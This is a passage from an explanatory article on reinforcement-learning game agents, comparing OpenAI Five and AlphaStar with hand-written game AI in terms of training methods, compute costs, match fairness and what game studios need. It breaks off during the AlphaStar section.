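# Superhuman Game Agents and What They Cost: OpenAI Five, AlphaStar, GT Sophy and the Needs of Game Studios

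## What is a game's built-in AI, and how does a trained agent differ from it?

A game's built-in AI is the program that controls the opponents and teammates that come with the game. In most games, programmers write it by hand as rules for where to stand, when to shoot and when to run. A trained agent learns its behaviour through reinforcement learning. It plays the game repeatedly, receives a score for what happens, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Three such agents became famous. OpenAI Five beat the world champions of the team game Dota 2 in 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II that same year, and Sony AI's GT Sophy outraced some of the best players of the driving game Gran Turismo in 2021.

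Few commercial games have used agents like OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and GT Sophy, and a common explanation is cost. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the game publisher Electronic Arts (EA), describes training superhuman agents with large models as "impractical for game studios with limited resources aiming for human-like agents". Whether that is right depends on what such training costs and on what a studio wants from an opponent.

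In this field, an agent is a program that observes the game and chooses actions. Built-in AI also fits that description, but researchers use "agent" mainly for programs that learned their behaviour.

### Rules written by hand

The simplest built-in AI is a finite state machine, which consists of a character's possible behaviours, called states, and the conditions for switching between them. *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner* (2025) gives the classic example of a guard who patrols an area and follows the player once he discovers them.

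The rules for a built-in AI multiply quickly, as a football goalkeeper shows. A programmer might start with one rule that keeps the goalkeeper on the line between the ball and the centre of the goal and makes him dive when somebody shoots. That works for a long shot. But when a striker comes through alone, a keeper who stays back leaves too much of the goal open, so the programmer adds a state in which he runs out to close the space. With two strikers, running out invites a pass across the box, so the new state needs an exception. The programmer also needs separate states for corner kicks, for loose balls the keeper could reach first, and for when an earlier rule has left him stranded far from goal. Each new state needs conditions for switching to and from every other state, and six states allow thirty different switches.

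*Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) describes the goalkeeper in the football game EA Sports FC 25 as a state machine with states such as saving and positioning. The positioning state is itself another state machine. The sudden jumps between states are visible on the pitch, and developers find the system hard to extend. EA built a test suite for this goalkeeper and later enlarged it for a trained one. The suite holds 344 hand-made situations.

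Programmers have better tools than the bare state machine. A behaviour tree arranges decisions in a hierarchy. Nodes at the bottom carry out single tasks, such as moving, aiming or taking cover, and nodes above them determine which tasks run and in what order. Behaviour trees began in first-person shooters, and according to *Learning and Executing Re-usable Behaviour Trees from Natural Language Instruction* (2021), they now come with every major game-making tool, including Unreal Engine, CryEngine and Unity. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) tested both designs on the same robot. The robot behaved alike with both, but the tree was easier to maintain as the task grew more complex. With a planner, the programmer declares what each action requires and what it changes, and the program searches for a chain of actions that leads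 to a goal. A utility system scores the available actions at each moment and picks the one with the highest score. The soldiers in EA's shooter Battlefield 6 run on a behaviour tree and a planner together.

Developers still have to handle special cases. For *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed seventeen people who make game agents at large studios, small studios and industrial laboratories. One engineer described a huge boss monster that ended up on a map meant for small creatures. It could not reach players who hid, so it stood there looking stupid. The fix was another script on top of its behaviour tree, which made the monster walk away from the hiding place to lure the player out. Another engineer said that changing one group of numbers in a utility system without changing the matching group leads to "dangerous behaviour accidentally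 very quickly".

Hand-written AIs also tend to play weakly, and studios often raise the difficulty by giving them advantages instead of improving their play. StarCraft II has ten difficulty levels, and the top three are labeled "Cheater". According to the StarCraft Wiki, the computer can see the player's units on all three, and on the highest its workers also bring back two extra minerals per trip. *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* (2014) puts that bonus at 40% and describes the stock AI as mainly a way for new players to learn the game. In Warzone, another strategy game, a computer player on "Easy" loses a quarter of its oil production and one on "Insane" gets double, according to the game's *Difficulty Levels*.

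It is hard to make an opponent weaker without making it look broken. Two of the engineers whom Jacob and colleagues interviewed found it more difficult to design a good opponent for a novice than for an experienced player. In a shooter's story campaign, an easy enemy can fire slow projectiles that the player has time to dodge. Slow projectiles would ruin the illusion in a match where the computer stands in for another human, so there the developers add noise to its aim. Designing such opponents is a different task from making a program play well. *A Resourceful Reframing of Behavior Trees* (2018) contrasts research programs that aim at optimal play with game characters, whose designers want both believable reactions and particular experiences for the player. The StarCraft Wiki says the original game's campaign opponents were "designed to lose while giving the player some fun".

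### Behaviour learned from reward

Reinforcement learning replaces the list of rules with a loop, which *Part 1* of OpenAI's tutorial on the subject describes. The agent receives an observation of the game and chooses an action. The game then advances, and the agent receives a reward, a number measuring how good or bad the new situation is. Each pass through the loop is called an environment step, or a sample.

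Sestini and colleagues built a trained version of the goalkeeper. Its observation is a list of about 110 numbers that describe the keeper's own position and speed, the location of the ball and the goal, and similar details for the five opponents and four teammates nearest the goal. A neural network turns these into three numbers, two for the spot to move towards and one for how hard to run. This function from observation to action is called the policy. It chooses an action every five frames, or twelve times a second in a game running at 60 frames a second.

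Designers shape such a network's behavior through a reward function, which scores each moment of play, instead of writing rules for situations like corner kicks. EA's version rewards the keeper for catching or deflecting the ball, adds a small, continuous reward for standing where its body covers most of the goal, and subtracts points for jerky movement. Without that penalty, the agent could save more shots by never standing still, because it doesn't get tired as a human keeper does.

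Training aims at the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. This sum is the discounted return:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward t steps from now, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. EA set it to 0.997. At twelve decisions a second, a save two seconds from now is 24 steps away, so it counts for 0.997²⁴, or about 0.93, as much as an immediate one. With γ at 0.9, it would count for 0.08 as much, and the keeper would have almost no incentive to take up a good position before the shot.

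There is an obvious difficulty: a save is one event at the end of a long run of small movements. The value function helps with that. The value V(s) of a situation s is the return that the agent can expect from there if it carries on with its present policy, and it obeys a simple consistency rule, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = expected value of [ r + γV(s′) ]

where r is the next reward and s′ the situation that follows. In words, a position is worth the reward it brings now plus the discounted worth of the position it leads to. Suppose the keeper stands on his line with a striker approaching, and the estimated value is 0.4. He takes a step forward and the estimate rises to 0.5. Nobody has shot yet, but training already has a reason to make that step more likely.

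Actor-critic methods build on this with two functions, usually both neural networks. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the actor as the policy, which selects an action, and the critic as the function that estimates the future rewards of each possible action. The critic improves by comparing its predictions with the rewards that follow, and the actor becomes more likely to choose actions that the critic rates highly. OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and GT Sophy all learned by some version of this method. The critic is used only during training, so the agent can play a match with just the actor.

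Developers therefore correct the two kinds of opponent differently. To fix a hand-written keeper, a programmer finds the responsible state and edits it, which may break other behaviour that depends on it. To fix a trained one, the developer changes the reward function or the practice situations and trains again. Sestini and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a professional goalkeeper who cannot program can still help decide what to reward. They also acknowledge the drawback that no one can open the network and find the line that made the keeper rush out.

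In practice, developers mix the two kinds. EA trained only the goalkeeper's positioning and left the rest of the state machine in place. Even OpenAI Five followed hand-written scripts for some things, including the order in which its heroes bought equipment (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

### Where the experience comes from, and why it takes so much

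A goalkeeper agent needs opponents to shoot at it during training, and EA used strikers controlled by the game's built-in AI. The common alternative in competitive games is self-play, in which the agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. A known weakness of self-play is that an agent that only learns to beat its latest version can cycle through the same strategies forever. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) explains this with rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy beats one rival and loses to another. For this reason, designers usually include older copies among the opponents.

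Imitation learning trains a policy on recorded human games. The policy learns to predict what the player did at each moment, without a reward function. This gives an agent a sensible starting point, but a game still in development usually has no recordings to train on.

Reinforcement learning algorithms also differ in how they use old experience. An on-policy method learns only from fresh play by the current policy, so after each round of updates it discards what it has collected and plays again. An off-policy method stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly, so a save by an earlier version of the goalkeeper can help train the current one. The replay ratio is the number of network updates per new environment step. Reusing experience generally improves sample efficiency, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes, which means the method needs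 fewer environment steps to reach a given level of play.

Training that takes fewer steps does not always finish sooner, though. For Battlefield 6, Sestini and colleagues could run 240 soldiers at once in a version of the game without graphics. They could therefore collect experience quickly, and they chose a simple on-policy algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). EA Sports FC 25 gave them only about 120 samples a second from five copies of the game on one development machine, so they chose an off-policy algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), to learn more from each sample.

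Trial and error needs many samples partly because an untrained policy acts more or less at random and seldom earns a reward worth learning from. When a goalkeeper agent does make a save, it may follow a hundred small decisions, and only the average over many attempts separates the decisions that helped from the incidental ones. Useful situations can also be rare. A full football match gives the goalkeeper only a few, so EA trained its agent on staged ones, such as a lone striker or a corner kick.

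The hardest improvements for an agent to learn are those that require it to play worse first. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more, so training pushes it back to ground units. To discover good air play, it would have to chance on a precise sequence of commands over thousands of steps.

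A reduced experiment, with one map, one pairing of races and ten billion training steps, measured how much human data matters. Agents were rated with Elo, the chess rating system, with a bot that never acts set at 0. The game's built-in "very easy" bot scored 418 and its "elite" bot 603. An agent that learned without any human data reached 149, while the same system scored 1,540 when it started from human games and kept using them. At least in this game and with this algorithm, ten billion steps of training without human data left an agent weaker than the easiest built-in bot.

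The time needed for a given number of training steps depends on how fast the game runs, and commercial games run slowly. Jacob and colleagues interviewed an engineer who started with five samples a second and needed "a couple of millions". At that rate, two million samples take more than four and a half days if nothing crashes. The engineer expected a single experiment to take a couple of weeks.

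### Dota 2, StarCraft II and Gran Turismo

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete to destroy a building called the ancient in the enemy base. Each player controls one hero, and much of the map is hidden. Berner and colleagues count about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game. OpenAI Five typically had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from at a given moment.

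StarCraft II is usually played one against one. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), gathers resources, builds an army, and wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Players see only what their own units see, and strategies counter one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that a player has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, because a single command can go to any subset of the units and target any place in view.

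In Gran Turismo, a realistic racing simulation for the PlayStation, a driver mainly accelerates or brakes and steers left or right. The game is difficult because the driver must be precise at the limit of the tyres' grip, with other cars inches away, and follow an etiquette that nobody has fully written down. Human stewards judge collisions by context, and they may penalise a driver who hits the car in front even if that car braked slightly early.

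### What counts as success

Reports of strong game agents use at least three different standards. The easiest to meet is beating the built-in AI. The policy that Vinyals and colleagues trained only to predict human moves, before any reinforcement learning, beat StarCraft II's built-in elite bot in 87% of Protoss-versus-Protoss games. A claim to have beaten the built-in AI also means little unless it names the difficulty level. *JEV-Star* (2026) describes an agent that uses a language model for planning. The agent won both its games against level 7, the strongest level that doesn't cheat, and lost its only game against level 8, which gets extra vision. Three games are too few to estimate a win rate, but they show that the result can depend on the level.

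Beating the best humans is much harder than beating the built-in AI, and it raises a question of fairness that beating the built-in AI does not. A program can issue tens of thousands of commands a minute or see the whole map at once, as earlier StarCraft bots did. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" for such matches, and they worked with professional players to set AlphaStar's limits on speed and vision. "Superhuman" therefore means better than the best people under stated match conditions, which for OpenAI Five included a limit of 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

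Human-like play is another separate aim. It can refer to skill, style or both, so anyone claiming it needs to state how they measured it. An accurate imitation of a beginner would be human-like but would lose to almost everybody. Sestini and colleagues at EA had the opposite problem. Early on, they found it relatively easy to train a goalkeeper that beat the built-in AI, but it moved so restlessly that it was neither credible nor likely to be fun to play against. They decided that smooth movement mattered more than performance, and changed what they rewarded.

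Their remark about impractical training involves two of these aims, because it compares the expense of beating the best humans with the needs of studios that want human-like opponents. OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and GT Sophy are evidence about that expense, but they provide much less evidence about what a believable goalkeeper has to cost.

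## How did OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions?

OpenAI Five won with an existing algorithm and about 45,000 years of Dota 2 practice against itself, played over ten months. OpenAI, which built the agent, had expected to need new ideas, such as methods that break a long plan into shorter ones. But in its announcement of the victory, OpenAI (2019) wrote that the fundamental improvement was scale, and that most of the research had gone into achieving that scale.

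### What the network received and what it chose

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second. On every fourth frame, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values describing the game and chose an action for each of its five heroes. The values came from an interface that Valve, the game's publisher, provides for people who write bots. They described up to 189 units, with details such as position, attack damage and recent changes in health, and included more about the heroes, such as which spells were ready. The agent never processed the picture on the screen, because Berner and colleagues wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have required many times more computing.

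For each action, the network first picked a basic command, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell, from an average of about eight available. It then chose which of the 189 units to target, which square of a nine-by-nine grid to aim at, and how many frames to wait. With at most 30 commands and 4 possible delays, that makes 30 × 4 × 189 × 81, or about 1.8 million combinations. Most of them are unavailable at any given moment, which leaves 8,000 to 80,000 choices.

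The network had about 159 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most were in a long short-term memory (LSTM), a kind of recurrent network, which passes information from each step to the next. A Dota player needs memory because much of the map is hidden, and an enemy who went out of sight ten seconds ago may be about to reappear somewhere else.

Five copies of this network each played one of the team's five heroes. The copies had identical parameters but separate memories, and an extra input identified the hero each one controlled. They had no separate channel for messages, but one would have added little because teammates in Dota 2 share their vision, so the copies already received almost the same data.

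### From a played game to a better network

Training ran as a continuous loop across four groups of machines. Ordinary processors, called rollout workers, ran the games. At each step they sent observations to a pool of graphics chips (GPUs), which ran the network on about 60 observations at a time (a forward pass) and sent back the actions. The workers ran each game at about half its normal speed because each machine could then run slightly more than twice as many games at once.

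After 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, a worker sent its record to the optimizers without waiting for the game to finish. The optimizers were another pool of up to 1,536 GPUs. Each one stored incoming play in a buffer, drew 120 random samples of 16 steps, and calculated how the parameters should change. The system averaged these changes across all the optimizers and updated the network once. With all 1,536 GPUs, one update used 1,536 × 120 × 16 = 2,949,120 steps, and a slightly larger setting reached 3.1 million. After every 32 updates, the optimizers sent a new version of the network to a central store called the controller, and the forward-pass GPUs fetched it.

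The rule for changing the parameters was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the on-policy algorithm that EA later chose for its Battlefield soldiers. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced it at OpenAI. PPO begins by asking whether an action turned out better or worse than the value function had predicted. For a single step, the surprise is:

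δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the network values a hero's situation at 2.0. The hero attacks, collects a reward of 0.3, and ends up in a situation worth 1.9. If we ignore the tiny discount over one step, the attack went 0.2 better than expected. An attack can also have consequences that show up only later, so PPO adds the surprises of the following steps with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

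The total Âₜ is the estimated advantage of the action, and λ, which OpenAI set to 0.95, controls how fast the weights shrink. Actions with a positive advantage should become more likely and the others less likely.

The difficulty is how far to go. The recorded games show what happened under the old policy. If the policy changes a lot, they become a poor guide to what the new one will run into, and Schulman and colleagues found that repeated updates on the same data often wrecked the policy. PPO therefore keeps track of the ratio between an action's new and old probability, here written ρ, and maximises the average of:

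min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â )

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2. Suppose the old policy cast a certain spell 10% of the time in some situation, and the spell worked out well. Raising the probability to 12% improves the score for this sample, but raising it further adds nothing. If the spell worked out badly, lowering the probability improves the score only until it reaches 8%. When other samples have raised the probability of a bad action to 15%, the minimum in the formula keeps the full penalty in place, so training still lowers the probability.

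Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping, because on one task the unclipped agent did far worse than random. Those tasks were much smaller than Dota 2, but when OpenAI was looking for an algorithm that could learn the game, PPO was the first to make any progress. It has since become one of the most popular on-policy methods, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024).

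### Rewards and practice opponents

A game of Dota 2 involves some 20,000 decisions but only one final result, so OpenAI also rewarded events during the game. The team drew up the list of rewards at the start of the project from its own knowledge of the game and changed it little afterwards. Each hero received 5 points for a win, lost 1 for dying, and gained 0.006 for every unit of gold. Destroying an enemy defensive building earned between 2.25 and 6 points. Killing an enemy hero also brings a lot of gold and experience, so the 0.6 points deducted for each kill only made the total reward less extreme.

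OpenAI adjusted these rewards in several ways to avoid encouraging the wrong behavior. It subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that the two sides could not both do well by leaving each other alone. Heroes also grow much stronger and collect rewards faster as a game goes on, which would have concentrated training on the late game. To prevent this, every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40% for every ten minutes played, so gold earned forty minutes into a game counted for about 13% as much as gold earned at the start.

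Another setting, which OpenAI called team spirit, determined how far the heroes shared their rewards:

hero's final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

The parameter τ set how much the five heroes shared their rewards. At 0, each hero learned only from its own rewards, and at 1, all five received the team's average. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. Low values worked better while the agent was still learning to fight, because sharing rewards makes it harder to tell which hero's actions earned them. OpenAI also lengthened the agent's time horizon from one minute to fourteen.

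To find out whether the detailed list was necessary, OpenAI trained a smaller agent only on wins and losses. It measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. OpenAI's own hand-written bot, which could beat beginners but not regular amateurs, scored about 105, and the version that played the world champions scored 254. The agent trained only on wins and losses reached 155, but it needed much more experience to get there than an agent trained with the full list, so the list mainly reduced the amount of practice needed.

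OpenAI Five trained through self-play. The current network played itself in 80% of games and an older version in the other 20%. Each older version had a score that determined how often it appeared, and the score fell whenever the current network beat it. The network therefore played more often against the versions it still struggled to beat.

Self-play alone didn't produce enough variety. Dota 2 has a powerful neutral monster called Roshan, which gives a valuable reward to the team that kills it. Early in training the heroes were far too weak to do that, and by the time they were strong enough they had learned to stay away. OpenAI solved this by giving Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, so that even weak heroes sometimes killed it. It also varied the heroes, their starting strength and their equipment. In addition, it assigned heroes to random parts of the map and penalised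 them for leaving, but this later turned out to have made little difference.

The system took no data from human games except statistics on which items people usually buy, which OpenAI used to vary the equipment. That would suit a studio whose game has no players yet, though the studio would need a great deal of simulated play to make up for the missing data.

### Why the system needed so many new games

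OpenAI ran smaller experiments to see how the scale of training helped. The experiments used an eighth of the batch size of Rerun, a later training run, and covered about the first week of learning.

In one experiment, OpenAI increased the batch from about 123,000 steps to 983,000 and used eight times as many machines. The agent reached a TrueSkill of 175 about 2.5 times as fast. From this, Berner and colleagues estimate that Rerun, which took two months, would have taken five with the smaller batch. For somebody on a budget, it matters more that an eighth of the machines running 2.5 times as long would do less than a third of the total work. The reduction may be smaller for a strong agent, because the benefit of large batches appeared to grow with skill, and nobody tested it up to professional level.

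The age of the data mattered more than OpenAI had expected. Early in the project, workers sent off their records only after a complete game, by which time the network had gone through thousands of updates. Learning from such old play was often useless or harmful. In a controlled test, a delay of about eight network versions, only a few minutes, slowed learning considerably. This is why the final system sent data in 34-second pieces. A test version that waited for perfectly fresh data learned about as much from each update, but took nearly three times as long in real time.

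OpenAI also tested whether the agent could learn more from each game if the optimizers reused the data. It cut the number of rollout workers to a half, a quarter and an eighth without changing the optimizers, so each sample was used more often. Using the data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. With an eighth of the workers, each sample was used about six times on average, and the agent got stuck below a TrueSkill of 75, well below the hand-written bot's rating.

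OpenAI measured learning speed in network updates, so reusing samples was worse than the result suggests. An agent that uses every sample twice and learns half as fast by that measure needs just as many new games as before and twice the work from the optimizers. Some of the slowdown may have come from less varied games, since fewer workers play fewer games at once. Most settings had only a single run, but the slowdowns were far larger than the usual variation between runs. With PPO, at least in this setting, OpenAI had to keep producing new games, and at the peak it used 172,800 processors to do so. This result does not carry over to off-policy algorithms such as the one EA used for its goalkeeper.

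### Ten months with one network

The optimizers used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computing to train the version of OpenAI Five that played the world champions. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The figure excludes the machines that played the training games and ran the forward passes. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months because OpenAI repeatedly stopped and restarted from an earlier version.

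During those months, Valve released new versions of Dota 2, and OpenAI extended the agent to handle more observations, actions and items. Changing a network's inputs or size ordinarily means training a new one. OpenAI instead developed a set of techniques, which it called surgery, for transferring a trained network to a changed design without losing its skill.

The simplest case is adding units to a layer. Engineers give the new units random incoming connections and set their outgoing connections to zero. The new units then have no effect on the rest of the network, so the agent plays exactly as before. If the units turn out to be useful, later training changes those outgoing connections from zero. Engineers can add new observations in the same way.

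In August 2018 OpenAI doubled the size of OpenAI Five's LSTM, which increased the network from about 44 million parameters to 157 million. The engineers could not isolate the new units because the units of an LSTM feed back into one another. Instead, they gave the new units random connections small enough not to reduce the agent's skill noticeably.

OpenAI had to introduce changes to the agent's actions gradually. In Dota 2, a player can pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately, which is called buyback. A script originally decided when to do this. When OpenAI gave the network this decision all at once, the network made it badly, and the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which both teams wasted their buybacks. OpenAI went back and gave the network control of buyback in a few games at first, then gradually in more.

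The team performed more than twenty successful surgeries, about one every two weeks. The last one moved the agent to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against the champions. Surgery couldn't easily remove anything from the network, so leftovers accumulated. While looking into a failed surgery, someone on the team set 128 leftover parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original, an improvement nobody could explain.

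To measure what surgery had saved, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch with the final game version and network design, in a run it called Rerun.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Computing by the optimizers (petaflop/s-days) | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Training time | 180 days over ten months | about two months |
| Optimizer GPUs | 480 to 1,536 | 512 |
| Forward-pass GPUs | 500 to 1,440 | 512 |
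| Processors running games | 80,000 to 172,800 | 51,200 |
| Steps per batch | 0.98 to 3.1 million | 0.98 million |

Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped it. The paper's main text gives Rerun's duration as two months, but its dates, May 18 to June 12, 2019, are less than four weeks apart. An appendix gives the end date as July 12, which fits the two-month duration, so the June date is probably an error.

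Rerun produced a stronger agent with a fifth of the computing, and Berner and colleagues say that anyone with a finished game should train from scratch instead of using surgery. OpenAI did not have that option, because Rerun used settings that the team had worked out during the original ten months. Restarting after each of twenty major changes would have taken about 40 months, by the team's rough estimate. Even with those settings, the agent's skill declined during Rerun, which had not happened the first time. The cause was an item called Divine Rapier, which falls to the ground when its owner dies and can end up with the enemy. When the team repeated the run without the item, the agent's skill kept rising.

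For a game studio, 150 petaflop/s-days is closer to the compute needed to repeat a known solution than to find one. A studio that trains opponents while it is still designing the game has to find a solution, as OpenAI originally did, while the rules change every few weeks.

### The matches

The agent's record against people improved slowly. OpenAI (2018) first presented it in June 2018, after it had beaten amateur teams in heavily restricted games. On August 5 it won two out of three games against strong players, most of them former professionals. According to OpenAI (2018), it lost the third after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it, and it had estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game started.

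Later that month, OpenAI Five played two games at The International, Dota 2's world championship, and lost both. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. OpenAI had no more machines to add, so it trained the agent for longer, and by the following April the agent had used eight times as much computation. The new version won 99.9% of its games against the August version, although the August version had to play on a release of Dota 2 it had not trained on.

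On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG opened with an unusual set of heroes, hoping to exploit OpenAI Five's supposed weakness against early ambushes and unpredictable play. OpenAI's program for picking heroes, which had calculated the chances for all 4.9 million possible pairings of teams, rated the choice poorly. OG's first pick raised the program's estimate of OpenAI Five's chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%. The estimate dropped when OG killed several heroes about five minutes into the game, then rose to 95% at around 18 minutes, when OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row. OpenAI Five won that game in 38 minutes and the second in 21.

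Two games can show that an agent plays very well, but not whether it has a weakness that someone could find with more time. Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, similarly complain that such events produce headlines but little evidence about a method's strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI had the same concern, and from April 18 to 21 it let anyone on the internet play against the agent.

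In this event, the Arena, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games, and OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before play had properly begun. Most of these teams presumably quit because they were losing or disliked their heroes, but some may have lost their connection. Excluding these games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%.

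Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 victories. One team won ten, and *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reports that those wins were consecutive. The agent did not learn during the Arena (WIN.gg, *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*), so a team that had found a working plan could use it again. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat (*OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*) that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-written bots suffer from. That seems right, given how few teams won at all. But ten straight wins against an opponent that beats nearly everybody are very unlikely to be luck, which suggests that one team had found a repeatable way to win within four days. A studio would have to expect the same from its players, who have years to look for one.

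### Was it a fair contest?

Critics objected early on to the agent's reflexes. In June 2018 it reacted in 80 milliseconds on average, faster than any person. The final version averaged 217 milliseconds, with a range of 167 to 267. People in laboratory tests take about 250 milliseconds to respond to something they see. A player in a crowded fight is probably slower than that, while the agent's reaction time never depended on what else was happening. Canaan and colleagues cite the researcher Mike Cook, who watched the 2018 matches and saw the agents interrupt spells and combine abilities in ways that looked impossible for humans, even though the delay was already about 200 milliseconds.

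OpenAI Five also had an advantage in information. It received only information that the rules make available to a human player, but it received all of it at once, 7.5 times a second. A person has to move the view around the map and click on units to learn the same things. An article in Motherboard, which Canaan and colleagues quote, compared OpenAI Five to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy". Berner and colleagues acknowledge the difference and doubt that it affected the results much, but they did not test this. The advantage probably helped most in large fights, where several players have to react to many units together, and OpenAI Five relied heavily on those fights.

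The scripts are a weaker objection. Fixed rules decided which items the heroes bought, which of them they kept ready for use, and in what order they improved their abilities. They also controlled the courier, the unit that carries purchases to the heroes. OpenAI believes the agent would have played better if it had learned these things, in which case the scripts held it back against OG. But they also meant that the network never learned a part of the game that human players take seriously. Until August 2018 each hero also had its own indestructible courier, whose constant deliveries let the agent attack without ever going home to heal. That was a more damaging objection, but it no longer applied by the OG match because OpenAI had removed the rule before The International.

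OpenAI Five also had 45,000 years of practice, far more than any human could get. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that unlimited training data lets researchers "buy" skill without showing that a system can learn efficiently or cope with anything new. This counts against treating the victory as a sign of general intelligence, but the agent is no weaker at Dota 2 because of it. A studio would care about the amount of practice mainly as an expense.

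The most serious restriction was on the game itself. Both teams had to choose from the 17 heroes, out of 117, that OpenAI Five could play. The rules also excluded four items that let a player control several units at once, because OpenAI wanted to avoid the extra engineering. Although these limits applied to both teams, OpenAI Five had practiced only the reduced game, while OG had prepared for the full one.

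It is unclear how hard it would have been to add the other hundred heroes. In a small experiment, training with 80 heroes instead of 17 made the early stages only about 20% slower. But when OpenAI tried to expand the real agent's selection to 25 heroes, the agent reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players after several weeks and was improving too slowly to be ready to play OG. OpenAI returned to the smaller selection and never established why progress was slow. A company that sells Dota 2 could not limit the selection this way, because its customers expect opponents that can play every hero in the game.

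## How did AlphaStar reach Grandmaster level in StarCraft II?

AlphaStar first learned by imitating human players, then trained for 44 days in a league of twelve agents, nine of which were trained to find weaknesses in the others. OpenAI Five had used almost nothing from human games and trained only against itself. DeepMind had reason to doubt that this approach would be enough for StarCraft II. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced its research tools for the game, reported that standard reinforcement learning agents could not learn to beat even the easiest built-in AI.

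### Imitating human games

Blizzard, which publishes StarCraft II, releases anonymised recordings of ranked games. Vinyals and colleagues took 971,000 of them, all by players in the top 22% of the rankings, and trained one network for each race to predict the player's next command. At each step the network received a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with details such as health and position, along with a coarse map and its memory of the game so far. It then chose a command piece by piece: the type of action, the units to carry it out, the target, and how long to wait before its next observation. After this training, the complete network design beat the built-in Elite bot in 87% of games, compared with 7% for a plain baseline network.

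The network also received a summary of the strategy that the player had followed. The summary listed the first 20 units and buildings in order, along with the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared at any point in the game. In 10% of cases the summary was blank, so the network learned to play with or without one. If the summary came from a game with early aircraft, the network would try to play that way. In the second stage, DeepMind could use these summaries to make the network play unusual strategies.

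DeepMind then trained the networks a little further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. This fine-tuning raised the win rate against the Elite bot from 87% to 96% when both sides played Protoss. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced an earlier version that January, puts the Elite bot at around the level of the gold league, the third of seven, so even a 96% win rate is weak evidence of how the agents would do against good players. On Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking service, the fine-tuned agents reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. Almost all the recordings came from players rated above 3,500, so imitation produced agents in the lower part of the group they had copied.

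That level is already too strong for most players, and the agents reached it without a reward function or self-play. A studio that only wanted a competent opponent and already had many recorded games might stop at this point.

### Learning to win while staying close to human play

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the agents received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for longer games. DeepMind relied on human data to steer the agents towards sensible play, instead of writing rewards for events during the game as OpenAI had done for Dota 2.

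Each agent started as a copy of the imitation agent, and throughout training DeepMind penalized it more the further its choices drifted from the imitation agent's. DeepMind also often gave the main agents a strategy summary from a randomly chosen human game and rewarded them for following it. One such reward depended on the edit distance between the agent's build order and the human player's, meaning the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. Each of these rewards was active only a quarter of the time, so the agents also had many games in which to develop their own strategies.

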